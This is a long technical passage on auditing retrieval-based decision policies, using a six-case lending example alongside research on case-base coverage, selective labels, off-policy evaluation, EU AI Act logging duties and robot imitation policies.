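The function f measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β depend on the task. If α and β differ, x can be more similar to y than y is to x. People in Tversky's studies considered North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Ordinary distance can't represent this asymmetry because it is the same from x to y as from y to x.

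The direction in which a new case differs from a stored one can matter, as well as the distance. In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, a seller who fails to sell at $10 can safely assume that $12 will fail too, but a sale at $10 is only indirect evidence about $12. Direction matters to the lender too. Case F, with an income of 80 and a debt of 15, repaid. One new applicant has an income of 120 and a debt of 10, and another has an income of 40 and a debt of 20. Both are 40.3 units from F, but F's repayment is much better evidence that the first will repay, because the first has more income and less debt than F, while the second has less income and more debt.

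Hand-written similarity measures at least name their respects. *Developing A Case-Based Reasoning Model for Safety Accident Pre-Control and Decision Making*, which covers accidents in construction, uses a common form that scores each attribute separately and combines the scores with weights:

similarity = Σ ωᵢ · simᵢ / Σ ωᵢ

An auditor can read the weights ωᵢ and will often find plenty to dispute. *Case-based reasoning for emergency response planning of coal mine gas explosion accidents* reports that eight experts gave answers from 0.15 to 0.50 when asked how much weight the time of an accident should have. After the organisers showed them the combined results and asked again, the answers ranged from 0.17 to 0.49.

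A range that wide can change which case the system retrieves. Suppose one past accident matches the present one perfectly on time and scores 0.4 on everything else, while another scores 0.2 on time and 0.7 on the rest. With a weight of 0.15 on time, their overall similarities are 0.49 and 0.63, so the system retrieves the second. With a weight of 0.50, they are 0.70 and 0.45, so it retrieves the first. Repeated rounds may bring the experts closer together, but their agreement does not show that the weight suits the decision. To show that, someone would have to check whether cases retrieved with it led to better responses.

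In case-based decision theory, similarity is the decision-maker's own judgement. Gilboa and Schmeidler give the example of the debate over sending American troops to Bosnia. Supporters of intervention cited the Gulf War, opponents cited Vietnam, and both could point to real likenesses. *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002) shows how one could in principle infer a person's similarity judgements from their choices, if those choices are consistent enough. This requires asking what the person would choose if past cases had turned out differently. The result describes how that person weighs cases, but does not show that they weigh them well.

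For a retrieval-based policy, a difference that the similarity measure leaves out is in some ways worse than a large distance. Suppose an applicant has the same income and debt as case F but wants to borrow in a foreign currency, which no earlier applicant did. The distance to F is zero even though the case base contains no such loan, and the lender could not detect this by any calculation from income and debt alone.

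## Inspection of the case base: coverage, gaps and contradictions

Even without knowing which features are missing, an auditor can find weaknesses in the lender's records by comparing the six cases before the policy is applied to new ones.

### Coverage and reachability

Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, wanted to know which cases a system could safely delete. They defined the coverage of a case as the set of problems it can solve, and the reachability of a problem as the set of cases that can solve it. Nobody can list every problem a system might meet, so they estimate both sets from the case base C by treating each stored case as a problem for the others:

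coverage(c) = the cases c′ in C that c can solve

reachability(c) = the cases c′ in C that can solve c

A case is pivotal if no other case can solve it, so deleting it leaves at least one problem the system can no longer solve. An auxiliary case is redundant because another case solves everything it solves and more.

Suppose that one loan case solves another if they are within 25 units of each other and have the same decision. A and B then solve each other, and so do C and F. D and E are both pivotal, because E has no other case within 25 units and D, a refusal, has only A and B, which are approvals. The auditor learns that the lender's only records of refusals are these two isolated cases.

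Smyth and Keane tested the idea on a property-valuation system that could hold 75 cases. When the system deleted redundant cases first and pivotal ones last, it still solved all 160 test problems. When it deleted cases by past usefulness, it solved 80% of them. *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model* (Smyth and McKenna, 2000) extended the model by joining cases with overlapping sets into competence groups, which contribute independently to what the system can solve. The lender's cases form four groups: A with B, C with F, D alone and E alone.

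These results depend heavily on what counts as solving. In their experiments, Smyth and McKenna counted a problem as solved if its similarity to the retrieved case exceeded a threshold. By that definition, A and B both solve D, although copying their decisions would approve an applicant whom the lender refused. A stricter definition compares the answers, which requires running the adaptation step on each pair. This is trivial if the policy copies decisions. If a language model writes the action, each comparison takes a model call, so the auditor can no longer inspect the case base without running the system.

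### The assumption that stored cases represent future problems

Stored cases can stand in for future problems only if the two are alike. Leake and Wilson (2011), in *How Many Cases Do You Need?*, call this the representativeness assumption and trace it to Smyth and McKenna, who defended it by arguing that case-based reasoning would otherwise be the wrong method for the task. That defence is fair for ordinary inputs, but the assumption is false by definition for novel inputs, which worry auditors most. Smyth and Keane acknowledged that their deletion policies would work less well if the assumption failed.

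Leake and Wilson were concerned that the few cases in a young case base may not be typical yet. They proposed drawing random problems from the whole range of possible problems and counting how many have a stored case within a similarity threshold. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, but someone has to decide which problems are possible, as with Sridhar and colleagues' most isolated state. If the lender considers incomes up to 100 and debts up to 50, about 85% of the possible applicants are within 25 units of a stored case. If it considers incomes up to 400 and debts up to 200, the figure is about 6%, and the case base provides no basis for choosing between the two ranges.

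### Leave-one-out testing

Leave-one-out testing removes one case, applies the policy to it using only the remaining cases, and compares the resulting decision with the recorded one. It repeats this for every case. The table shows the result for a lender that copies the decision from the single nearest case.

| Case left out | Recorded decision | Nearest other case | Distance | Copied decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
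| A | approved | B | 2.2 | approved |
| B | approved | A | 2.2 | approved |
| C | approved | F | 20.6 | approved |
| D | refused | B | 14.6 | approved |
| E | refused | C | 30.4 | approved |
| F | approved | C | 20.6 | approved |

The policy reproduces four of the six decisions, the same number as a policy that approved everyone. The overall score of 67% does not show that it gets both refusals wrong, and refusals are the decisions that protect the lender's money. Using three neighbours gives the same score and the same two errors.

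The test can also compare similarity measures. When similarity is measured by the ratio of debt to income, D and E become each other's nearest neighbours and the policy reproduces all six decisions. This is a small reason to prefer the ratio for applicants like these. Reproducing the decisions does not show that they were good, since the test counts approving B as correct even though B defaulted.

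The two measures still disagree about the applicant at (300, 150), and leave-one-out testing cannot settle which is right, because every test applicant is one of the six cases. The test copied decisions over distances of at most 30.4, while the new applicant is 258 from the nearest case. Another thousand applicants in the same range would make the score more precise but provide no evidence about an income of 300. The auditor can at least record 30.4 as the longest distance tested and treat any decision copied over a much longer distance as untested.

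Leake and Wilson compared leave-one-out estimates with actual accuracy on four public data sets. The estimates followed actual accuracy closely on two sets and did better than random sampling of the problem space on the other two. However, the test problems were drawn at random from the same data as the stored cases, so they were representative by design. The competence-group measure did worse because it kept rising almost linearly as cases were added, while actual accuracy levelled off.

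### Close cases with opposite decisions

Another check is to list each case's nearest neighbours and flag any close pair with opposite decisions. Such a pair can have at least three explanations:

- One record is wrong, because of a slip or because someone planted it.
- The records omit a feature that explains the difference, such as the currency of the loan.
- The right decision really does change between the two cases, as at a legal limit on debt.

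The lender's closest pair with opposite decisions is B and D, 14.6 units apart. Their incomes are similar but D owes more than three times as much, so the pair probably marks a real boundary. An auditor can often guess from the records whether a pair marks a boundary or contains an error, but confirming the guess takes outside information, such as the original application or the memory of whoever decided it. A wrong guess leads to the wrong remedy, because an erroneous record needs correcting or deleting, whereas a record at a real boundary is among the most valuable in the case base and should be kept.

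In *Monotonicity, Noise-Tolerance, and Explanations in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, Paulino-Passos considers a method from legal reasoning that represents some boundaries explicitly. A more specific case overrides a less specific one with the opposite outcome, so an acquittal for homicide in self-defence overrides a conviction for homicide. If the nearest cases all have the same outcome and the case base is consistent, the method gives that outcome. Paulino-Passos notes that it is unclear how to interpret the nearest cases as an explanation when their outcomes differ.

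The search also depends on the similarity measure. If the auditor looks for opposite outcomes instead of opposite decisions, straight-line distance pairs A, who repaid, with B, who defaulted, 2.2 units apart. The debt-to-income ratio pairs B with F, who repaid and earned two and a half times as much, at a distance of zero. That ratio did best in leave-one-out testing, but it cannot tell these two customers apart. A close pair like this can reveal what a measure or an embedding has discarded, but only if both cases are already in the case base.

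### Recording where a case stops applying

An auditor who has worked out why two similar cases differ can store the reason. A planning program described in *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* (Ihrig and Kambhampati, 1997) did this automatically. In the paper's example, a stored plan flies one package to an airport, and a new problem adds a second package. The program repeats the old decisions, then tries every way of extending the partial plan to include the second package. If they all fail, it traces the contradictions back to the facts of the new problem that caused them. Here, the old plan fails if the second package has the same destination but is not already at that destination, in the plane or on the plane's route. The program attaches this condition to the old plan, with a pointer to a plan that works. Each time it retrieves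 the old plan, it tests the condition and switches to the other plan if the condition is true.

On 30 problems with four packages each, the program took 32 seconds when it tested failure conditions, 916 seconds when it retrieved by similarity alone and 2,967 seconds when it planned from scratch. It solved every problem all three ways, so the gain was in speed. On problems with two packages, testing the conditions did not reduce the search. The comparison favours testing the conditions, because Ihrig and Kambhampati included only problems for which a similar stored plan had failed before.

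These conditions are close to ideal for an audit because they define, in terms of the problem itself, where a case stops applying. But the program could derive them only because it had a complete model of what every action does. A lender has no such model and no proof of what caused a default. The program also records a condition only after a failure, so case F would include no warning about foreign currency until a foreign-currency loan had failed.

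Dong and Shang (2026), in *Online Boundary-Aware Memory for Case-Based Reasoning Agents*, use a language model to write the conditions instead. Their system decides a stream of cases and receives the correct answer after each one. For each new case, it retrieves up to five similar past cases. If fewer than half of the pairs among them agree, it treats the new case as lying near a boundary. The model then compares the new case with the most similar past case that had a different answer, and stores what the two share and which feature separates them. Later cases refine this entry. In one example, a man had a cough, cystic fibrosis and COPD, a chronic lung disease. The model diagnosed a flare-up of COPD without the stored entry, but with it used the cystic fibrosis to reach the correct diagnosis, bronchiectasis.

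Dong and Shang tested the system on 1,000 legal cases, 1,764 patient profiles, 1,600 emails and 1,600 product reviews. The model had to choose the right holding from five for each legal case, and the patient profiles had 49 possible diagnoses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Claude Sonnet 4 as the language model.

| Method | Legal holdings | Diagnoses | Phishing emails | Fake reviews |
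|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 78.8 | 75.3 | 80.5 | 59.3 |
| Fixed examples | 79.6 | 77.5 | 84.7 | 62.5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory (stores procedures) | 80.5 | 80.7 | 88.2 | 63.5 |
| Mem0 (stores single facts) | 81.2 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 64.8 |
| Self-StreamICL (stores and retrieves cases) | 80.7 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 65.0 |
| Boundary-aware memory | 82.5 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 66.3 |

Self-StreamICL is the fairest comparison because it is the closest to an ordinary case memory. Boundary-aware memory beat it by 1.3 to 5.7 points, and by 0.7 to 4.9 points with another model, Mistral Large 3. Over five runs on the legal and medical tasks, the confidence intervals did not overlap.

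Stored rules can be unsound even when accuracy improves. One rule treated emails with crude formatting and obvious signs of fraud as genuine, on the grounds that they are spam reports from legitimate services, and treated emails with plausible stories as deceptive. It helped the model classify a real spam report correctly, but anyone reading it can see that it would also lead the model to accept a clumsy phishing email as genuine. This is a good reason to write such rules down where people can check them. Dong and Shang warn that noisy or biased feedback could entrench a spurious distinction, and they recommend expert review.

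The system also discards any case whose answer contradicts neighbours that mostly agree, assuming it is noise. Suppose D reached the lender last and the system retrieved the other five cases. Four are approvals and one is a refusal, so six of the ten possible pairs agree. This is above the threshold of one half, so the system would discard D. It would also discard E if E came last. D and E are the two pivotal cases in Smyth and Keane's model.

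Dong and Shang shuffled each data set, so later cases resembled earlier ones. Their results therefore provide evidence about easily confused cases within a familiar range, but little about novel inputs.

### Inspecting memories with millions of records

Several recent tools inspect the memories of language-model agents. *SimSkill* (2026) describes a traffic-simulation agent with a routine called memory-lint, which checks recent changes against the rest of the memory, repairs conflicts and outdated names, and logs every change. If the evidence for a repair is weak, the routine records the problem and leaves the entry unchanged. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) presents DerivAudit, a method that checks whether the history an agent distilled into a memory supports that memory. It searches beyond the sources the memory cites, because a memory can be valid even if its citations are incomplete.

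That check is possible only if the system kept the history. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes work on auditing agent memory as sparse and points out that without a record of where entries came from, an auditor can inspect only their current values. Another survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), reports that some teams learn more from a simple list of what changed in memory between two conversation turns than from conventional logs.

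The number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the memory. A million records form about 500 billion pairs. In *MELD* (2026), which describes a way to merge different agents' memories, scanning for records that might conflict with a new one took 3.8 milliseconds per thousand stored claims. At that rate, checking each of a million records against all the others would take about 44 days.

Approximate search greatly reduces the computation needed to find close pairs. Rubel, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Turbocharging PiPNN for Proximity and k-NN Graph Building*, found ten near neighbours for each of a billion embeddings in under 16 minutes. Methods like this miss some true neighbours, and a common target is to find 90% of them. If each record has a field for the decision, finding the pairs with opposite decisions takes almost no extra time.

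Judging whether two passages of text conflict takes much more computation. Pairing each of a million records with ten neighbours gives at least five million different pairs, and a language model may have to read each one. *When Memory Lies* (2026) reports that checking ten entries per call for outdated information, instead of one, cut the number of calls ninefold but lowered the F1 score, which penalises both missed entries and false alarms, by 2.7 points. A similar reduction from batching pairs would still leave more than half a million calls.

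People then have to review the results. On a small sample of 48 pairs, the conflict detector in *MELD* found all eight contradictions, but only 38% of its flags were correct. The best evidence from a large collection concerns Wikipedia, which is not a case base but has the same problem of scale. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) searched for contradictions to 700 randomly chosen facts. Their system flagged 44, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. At the same rate, a million records would produce about 63,000 flags, and one person spending five minutes on each would need roughly three years to review them. Sampling is a sensible alternative, since 700 facts were enough to estimate Wikipedia's error rate, but it leaves most individual errors unfound.

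Searching only among close pairs also misses some contradictions. The memory system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) detected between 64% and 69% of conflicts, depending on their type. About 60% of those it missed were between records too far apart for its nearest-neighbour search. Other contradictions involve more than two records. In a test from *LongHarness Bench* (2026), one memo names Ms Lee as the Algebra 101 teacher, another schedules her for a class on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third schedules the Algebra 101 teacher for a class on Friday at 2 p.m. Any two of these can be true together, so a search for contradictory pairs would not find the conflict.

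The number of defects in a case base is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, audited 575 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies. They built 49 tasks, each around one inconsistency, and ran three language models on them with the original and the repaired skills. The models read the skill in 97% of runs, but the weakest model followed the defect and failed in 30% of runs, compared with 12% for the strongest. Repairing the skills raised the average score by 0.136 for one model and 0.023 for another. The harm a bad record does therefore depends on the model that reads it, so an auditor can't judge it from the records alone.

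## Outcome records: what they reveal about the policy and what they leave out

Many cases include an outcome, so an auditor can also check how past decisions turned out. The six-case lender made four loans, and customers repaid three of them, or 75%. This figure is accurate but is weaker evidence about the policy than it looks.

### Only the chosen action has an outcome

D and E never received loans, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. If the lender had approved all six applicants, the repayment rate could have been from 50%, if both had defaulted, to 83%, if both had repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, and their main example was bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detaining someone before trial hides the outcomes that a risk-assessment tool tries to predict, such as whether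 that person would have missed the court date.

The range of possible repayment rates is as wide as the share of applicants the lender refused, here one third. Even six million records in the same proportions would not narrow it.

The records are more useful for evaluating policies stricter than the lender's own, because every loan such a policy would make already has an outcome. With the values used earlier (1 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default and 0 for a refusal), the lender's decisions were worth −2 in total. Approving only C and F would have been worth 2. Approving everyone would have been worth between −12 and 0, so an auditor can rank it below approving only C and F without knowing more about D and E. However, finding a good rule is easy after seeing the outcomes, so the auditor would need to test this one on other records.

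Disagreement between decision-makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. If one loan officer approves 90% of a group of applicants and another approves 60% of a similar group, the first officer's records include outcomes for people the second would have refused. Lakkaraju and colleagues used disagreements like this to evaluate predictions. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some people are so easy to judge that every expert refuses them. Their outcomes are never recorded, so any prediction about them is extrapolation.

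A policy that adds its own decisions to the case base can make such a gap look like evidence. Suppose the lender copies the nearest case, refuses an applicant at (29, 21) because of D, and stores that refusal. After one more refusal nearby, even a vote among the three nearest cases would be unanimous for refusing the next applicant with D's income and debt. The auditor would find three matching precedents, although the lender has never made a loan to any such applicant.

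Auditors can also ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded outcome. It uses standard accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and compares predictions with experts' guesses for the rest. This is better than leaving out the uncertain cases, but experts guessing about someone like D may rely on the same beliefs that led to the refusal.

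### Judgement and luck

Even for the loans the lender made, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision was sound. Borrowers A and B had almost the same income and debt, yet A repaid and B defaulted. Perhaps B was a poor risk, or perhaps both were good risks and B had bad luck.

If every loan has a 90% chance of repayment, the probability that exactly three of four customers repay is 29%. If every loan has a 50% chance, the probability is 25%. Four outcomes therefore provide little evidence about which chance is correct. With the values above, a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 83%. Distinguishing 90% from 83% with reasonable confidence would take roughly a hundred similar loans, but a policy that retrieves three neighbours has at most three outcomes to use.

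In tasks with many steps, the outcome also depends on what happened after the decision. Many language-model agents rely on an automatic judge to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and the judge's mistakes add further noise.

Some agents store outcomes in a way that makes luck matter more. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, describe a game-playing agent that came before Neural Episodic Control. For each state s and action a, it keeps only the highest return it has ever obtained, where the return R is the total reward from that point on, with later rewards sometimes counting for less:

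Q(s, a) ← max{ Q(s, a), R }

This rule is reasonable when nothing is random. If a sequence of moves once scored 10 from some position, it will score 10 again, and a lower score from the same position only means the agent played worse later. The Atari games in the tests were like this, and between about 10% and 60% of the agent's lookups, depending on the game, matched a stored state and action exactly. Blundell and colleagues state that the rule does not suit random environments, where it would make an agent strongly risk-seeking. They also tried storing the latest return, but that did worse in preliminary experiments.

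Suppose one action always returns 5, while another returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. After ten tries, the probability that the second action has returned 10 at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Its stored value is then 10, so the agent chooses it over the steady 5 and loses 4 per choice on average. This mistake is permanent because the stored value can never fall. More experience makes it more likely, with a probability of 99.5% after 50 tries. If the agent stored the average return instead, the second action would look better than the first after ten tries only about one time in 7,000.

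For a state it has never visited, the agent averages the stored values of the nearest states, 11 of them in the Atari tests. Averaging helps if the agent has tried the gamble only once in each of those states, because the average then includes the failures. If it has tried the gamble ten times in each, about 65% of the stored values are 10 and the average is about 6.5, which is still above 5.

Neural Episodic Control dropped the best-return rule. It moves the stored value only part of the way towards each new estimate, so the effect of a lucky result can fade (Ramani, 2019, *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*). An auditor who finds a stored 10 needs to know which rule produced it. Under the best-return rule, the 10 is a real past result, but the agent has discarded the failures that would put it in context. A lender that used this rule for applicants like A and B would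 keep A's repayment but discard the record of B's default.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Past decision-makers often knew more than they wrote down. Suppose 100 people apply with an income of 40 and a debt of 10. Half have secure jobs, which the loan officer learns in conversation but does not record. The officer lends to those 50, and 45 repay. Of the 50 people the officer refuses, only 25 would have repaid.

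A policy that retrieves these records finds a repayment rate of 90% at (40, 10), so a loan there appears to gain 0.4 on average. If the policy approves every applicant at (40, 10), the rate drops to 70% and the average loan loses 0.8. Job security is an unobserved confounder because it influenced both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the data.

Every record in this example is accurate. An auditor might notice that the officer approved 50 people and refused 50 others who look identical. This suggests a missing feature, but the records would look the same if the officer had tossed a coin, and then the 90% rate would be a fair estimate for everyone.

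*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives two examples of decisions that probably depend on private information: judges' rulings on pretrial release and loan applicants' choices about whether to accept a lender's terms. Applicants therefore also affect which outcomes exist, since someone who turns down a loan never repays it or defaults on it. The paper estimates a range instead of a single figure. Suppose a lender approved 50 of 100 applicants and 45 of them repaid. If it had approved all 100, the repayment rate could have been anywhere from 45% to 95%. If the auditor assumes that the refused applicants would have repaid at between half the approved group's rate and the full rate, the range narrows to 67.5% to 90%. That still includes the break-even rate of 83%, so the auditor can't tell whether approving everyone would have made money.

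*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives ranges for situations in which a decision-maker, such as a judge, may have had information that is missing from the data. It can give a single figure only by assuming that people with the same recorded features are alike in every other way that affects both selection and outcome, and that everyone had a real chance of selection. In the loan example, the first assumption is false for approvals, but this can't be detected from the 100 records.

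### Estimating how another policy would have done

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how a different policy would have performed. It is attractive in fields such as healthcare, where trying out a bad policy could hurt people.

A common method, importance sampling, gives each record a weight:

weight = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

The numerator is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action a in situation x, and the denominator is the same probability for the old policy. Suppose the loan officer approved 10 of 100 high-debt applicants at random, eight repaid, and the ten loans were worth −2 in total. For a new policy that approves all 100, each record has a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10, so the estimated total is −20. If one of the two defaulters had repaid, the estimate would have been +40, so a single customer determines whether the new policy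 appears to make or lose money.

In longer tasks, a record's weight is the product of its weights at each step. If the old policy had a one-in-two chance of taking the new policy's action at each of ten steps, a record that matches at every step has a weight of 1,024.

The method requires overlap, meaning that the old policy sometimes took the new policy's actions in similar situations. If the officer had refused all 100 high-debt applicants, there would be no loans to weight. Most retrieval-based policies always take the same action in the same situation, so their records overlap poorly with any policy that would act differently.

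Occasional random decisions would create some overlap. Blundell and colleagues' agent acted at random 0.5% of the time. With the eight actions available in Labyrinth, one of its test environments, each action other than the preferred one had a probability of 1 in 1,600. A record of such an action would have a weight of up to 1,600, so a stable estimate would require a great many such records. A lender could approve at random one in twenty of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and accept the losses as the cost of information, but a hospital could rarely justify withholding treatment to gather data.

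### Asking experts about the most influential records

A few records can determine the result, so someone should check them. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to choose which records to check. The researchers note that off-policy evaluation in healthcare often fails to separate obviously good policies from obviously bad ones.

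Their main estimator is itself a retrieval method. To value a treatment for a patient in a given state, it finds all recorded moments within a fixed distance at which a similar patient had that treatment. For each one, it adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of following the new policy from the patient's next state, and then it averages the results. The influence of record j is the relative change in the new policy's estimated value, v, when someone removes that record:

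influence = |v without j − v| / |v|

If no record's influence exceeds a threshold (5% in the experiments), the estimate appears stable. If some records exceed it, an expert judges whether they are typical. But if an influential record leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment that the new policy would give next, there is no overlap, and no expert is needed to determine that the data cannot be used to evaluate the policy.

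Gottesman and colleagues first used a simulator of tumour growth, in which they could calculate the policy's true value. The policy gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopped.

| Simulated data | Error of the estimate | What the method flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Enough records, predictable responses | under 1% | nothing |
| Too few records | 38% | a sequence that ends with no similar record |
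| Slightly random responses | 8% | several typical responses |
| Extreme outliers | 23% | the outliers |

The method separated the first two situations on its own. It flagged records in both of the other two, so the conclusion there depends on whether a clinician can tell typical responses from odd ones. Gottesman and colleagues argue that a clinician could, but they did not test this in the simulation.

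They then used real intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy they evaluated retrieved a patient's 50 nearest neighbours and recommended the most common treatment among them. They described each patient's state with 29 variables and allowed 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The case base came from 346 patients, and the evaluation used 6,863 recorded moments from another 346.

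The method flagged six of those moments, and an intensive-care doctor reviewed them. In one, which alone had an influence of 29%, a patient's recorded blood pressure fell sharply but nobody treated it. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable readings before and after, so the doctor concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another, a patient suddenly deteriorated but received fluids only at the next time step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected each record, it no longer had a high influence.

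This is one of the more practical results for an auditor, because a person can review six records but not 6,863. The corrections made the estimate less dependent on two suspicious records, but without knowing the policy's true value, no one could tell whether the estimate became more accurate. A record's influence also depends on the estimator. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three versions of importance sampling to the same simulated data, the five most influential patient histories were different each time.

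Checking influential records also won't reveal a confounder that affects many records equally. Suppose the officer who asks about job security has made 5,000 loans at (40, 10) instead of 50, still with 90% repaid. Removing one default changes the estimated value of a loan by less than 0.3%, below the 5% threshold. The method would flag no records, even though the estimate for a policy that approves everyone is 0.4 and should be −0.8.

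### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. As of December 2026, the Act's logging duties do not yet apply. For lending, they would have started on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

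*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and support later monitoring. The article does not mention retrieved cases, distances or versions of a case base. It specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record, among other things, which database they searched and which inputs led to a match. A retrieval-based lending system runs a similar search for every applicant, but this minimum does not apply to it.

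Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Banks keep them under the rules for financial records instead. Six months is short when a decision's outcome may take years to emerge, because an organisation could delete the log before anyone knows how the decision turned out.

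These logs might not even show which cases produced a decision, the easiest question in an audit, because a lender might comply with Article 12 by logging only applications and decisions. On a stricter reading, the log would also have to include distances, because a nearest neighbour 258 units away is arguably a situation in which the system may present a risk. Auditors need outcomes to judge whether the retrieved cases were good ones, and Article 12 does not mention outcomes. Even with a complete log, auditors would largely be unable to tell whether the similarity was relevant or where the policy will fail.

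Under the new regulation, the Act applies to systems already in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This rule is a poor fit for retrieval-based policies because a lender could replace every stored case, and so change many of its decisions, without altering the design of the software. It is unclear whether regulators would count that as a significant change.

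The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* applies this right to decisions based on most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including lending. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The postponement does not cover this article, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists the start date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify lending systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can use the right before then.

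If a retrieval-based lender compared average values and refused the applicant at (31, 6), it could explain the refusal by pointing to B, a customer with an income of 32 and a debt of 6 who defaulted. This explanation would sound clear, but it would reveal B's finances and would not tell the applicant whether B had been a poor risk or just unlucky.

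## Robot experiments: copying demonstrated actions in unfamiliar scenes

A robot usually succeeds or fails within minutes, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Researchers can therefore run a robot's policy repeatedly in an unfamiliar scene and count the failures.

### Opening cabinets by averaging demonstrations

VINN, a 2021 policy by Pari and colleagues, is an early example that used real camera images. The robot had to grip a cabinet handle and pull the door open. Three people recorded 71 training demonstrations in their kitchens using a hand-held grabber with a camera on it.

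VINN's encoder, the network that produces its embeddings, starts as a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and is then trained on the demonstration frames without the actions. In each training step it receives two copies of one frame, altered by random cropping, blurring and colour changes, and learns to give both copies similar embeddings. It therefore learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, including colour.

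In 30 runs on the three cabinets from the demonstrations, VINN opened the door 80% of the time. A network that predicted actions from the same kind of embedding succeeded 53.3% of the time, and one trained directly on the images never succeeded. Pari and colleagues then covered parts of one cabinet and ran each policy ten times per condition.

| Covered parts | Network using embeddings | VINN |
|---|---|---|
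| None | 90% | 80% |
| Signs and handle | 10% | 70% |
| Signs, handle and one bin | 0% | 50% |
| Signs, handle and both bins | 0% | 0% |

With ten runs each, the difference between 90% and 80% is a single run, but the difference between 70% and 10% is hard to explain by chance. The advantage probably comes from retrieving neighbours instead of predicting the action directly. Pari and colleagues suggest that the neighbours' movements tend to steer the arm back towards the demonstrated path after a mistake.

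The VINN paper summarises the three covered conditions as 40% success in novel scenes. These scenes were novel only in a narrow sense, because the cabinet came from the training data and the demonstrated movement was still the right one. With everything covered, the embedding no longer contained useful information. VINN has no fallback, so it kept averaging the actions of whichever frames were nearest.

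The experiments also show that a test on recorded data can be a poor guide to real runs. Pari and colleagues measured how far each policy's predicted actions were from the demonstrators' actions in 21 held-out demonstrations. VINN had a mean squared error of 0.092. A version that used the ImageNet encoder without further training had an error of 0.098 but never opened a door, while the network with 53.3% success had a larger error, 0.119. An auditor who ranked the policies by this error would have put the version that always failed ahead of that network. Leave-one-out testing has the same weakness, because it checks decisions only in situations that the demonstrator reached, not in those that the policy's own mistakes create.

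### A network that replays its demonstrations

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that some robots retrieve past actions even though nobody designed them to. They studied diffusion policies, a popular type of neural network for robot control. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and uses camera images to remove noise step by step until it has a short sequence of movements. A typical one has over 100 million parameters but learns from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. It has no case base and does not consult the demonstrations after training.

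He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using two cameras, one fixed and one on the robot's wrist. They recorded 30 demonstrations with the cup at evenly spaced positions, one for each position, and left an empty square in the middle of the workspace. After confirming that the policy could reproduce the demonstrations, they tested it in four kinds of changed scene:

- The cup stood between trained positions.
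- The cup moved slowly from one trained position to another across the empty square.
- The cup moved gradually from a trained position out of the fixed camera's view.
- The cup stayed at a trained position, but the researchers added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

A policy that had learned how the movement depends on the cup's position should blend neighbouring movements when the cup is between them. It should also get gradually worse as the cup moves away, and behave erratically when shown a cat. To check, He and colleagues defined a similarity score:

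S = 1 − (distance from the robot's movement to the closest demonstration) / (distance between the two closest demonstrations)

Suppose the two closest demonstrations are 8 cm apart on average. A movement halfway between them is 4 cm from each and scores 0.5. One that stays within 0.4 cm of a demonstration scores 0.95. An exact replay scores 1 even if the movement is useless, because the score measures only how closely the robot copies a demonstration.

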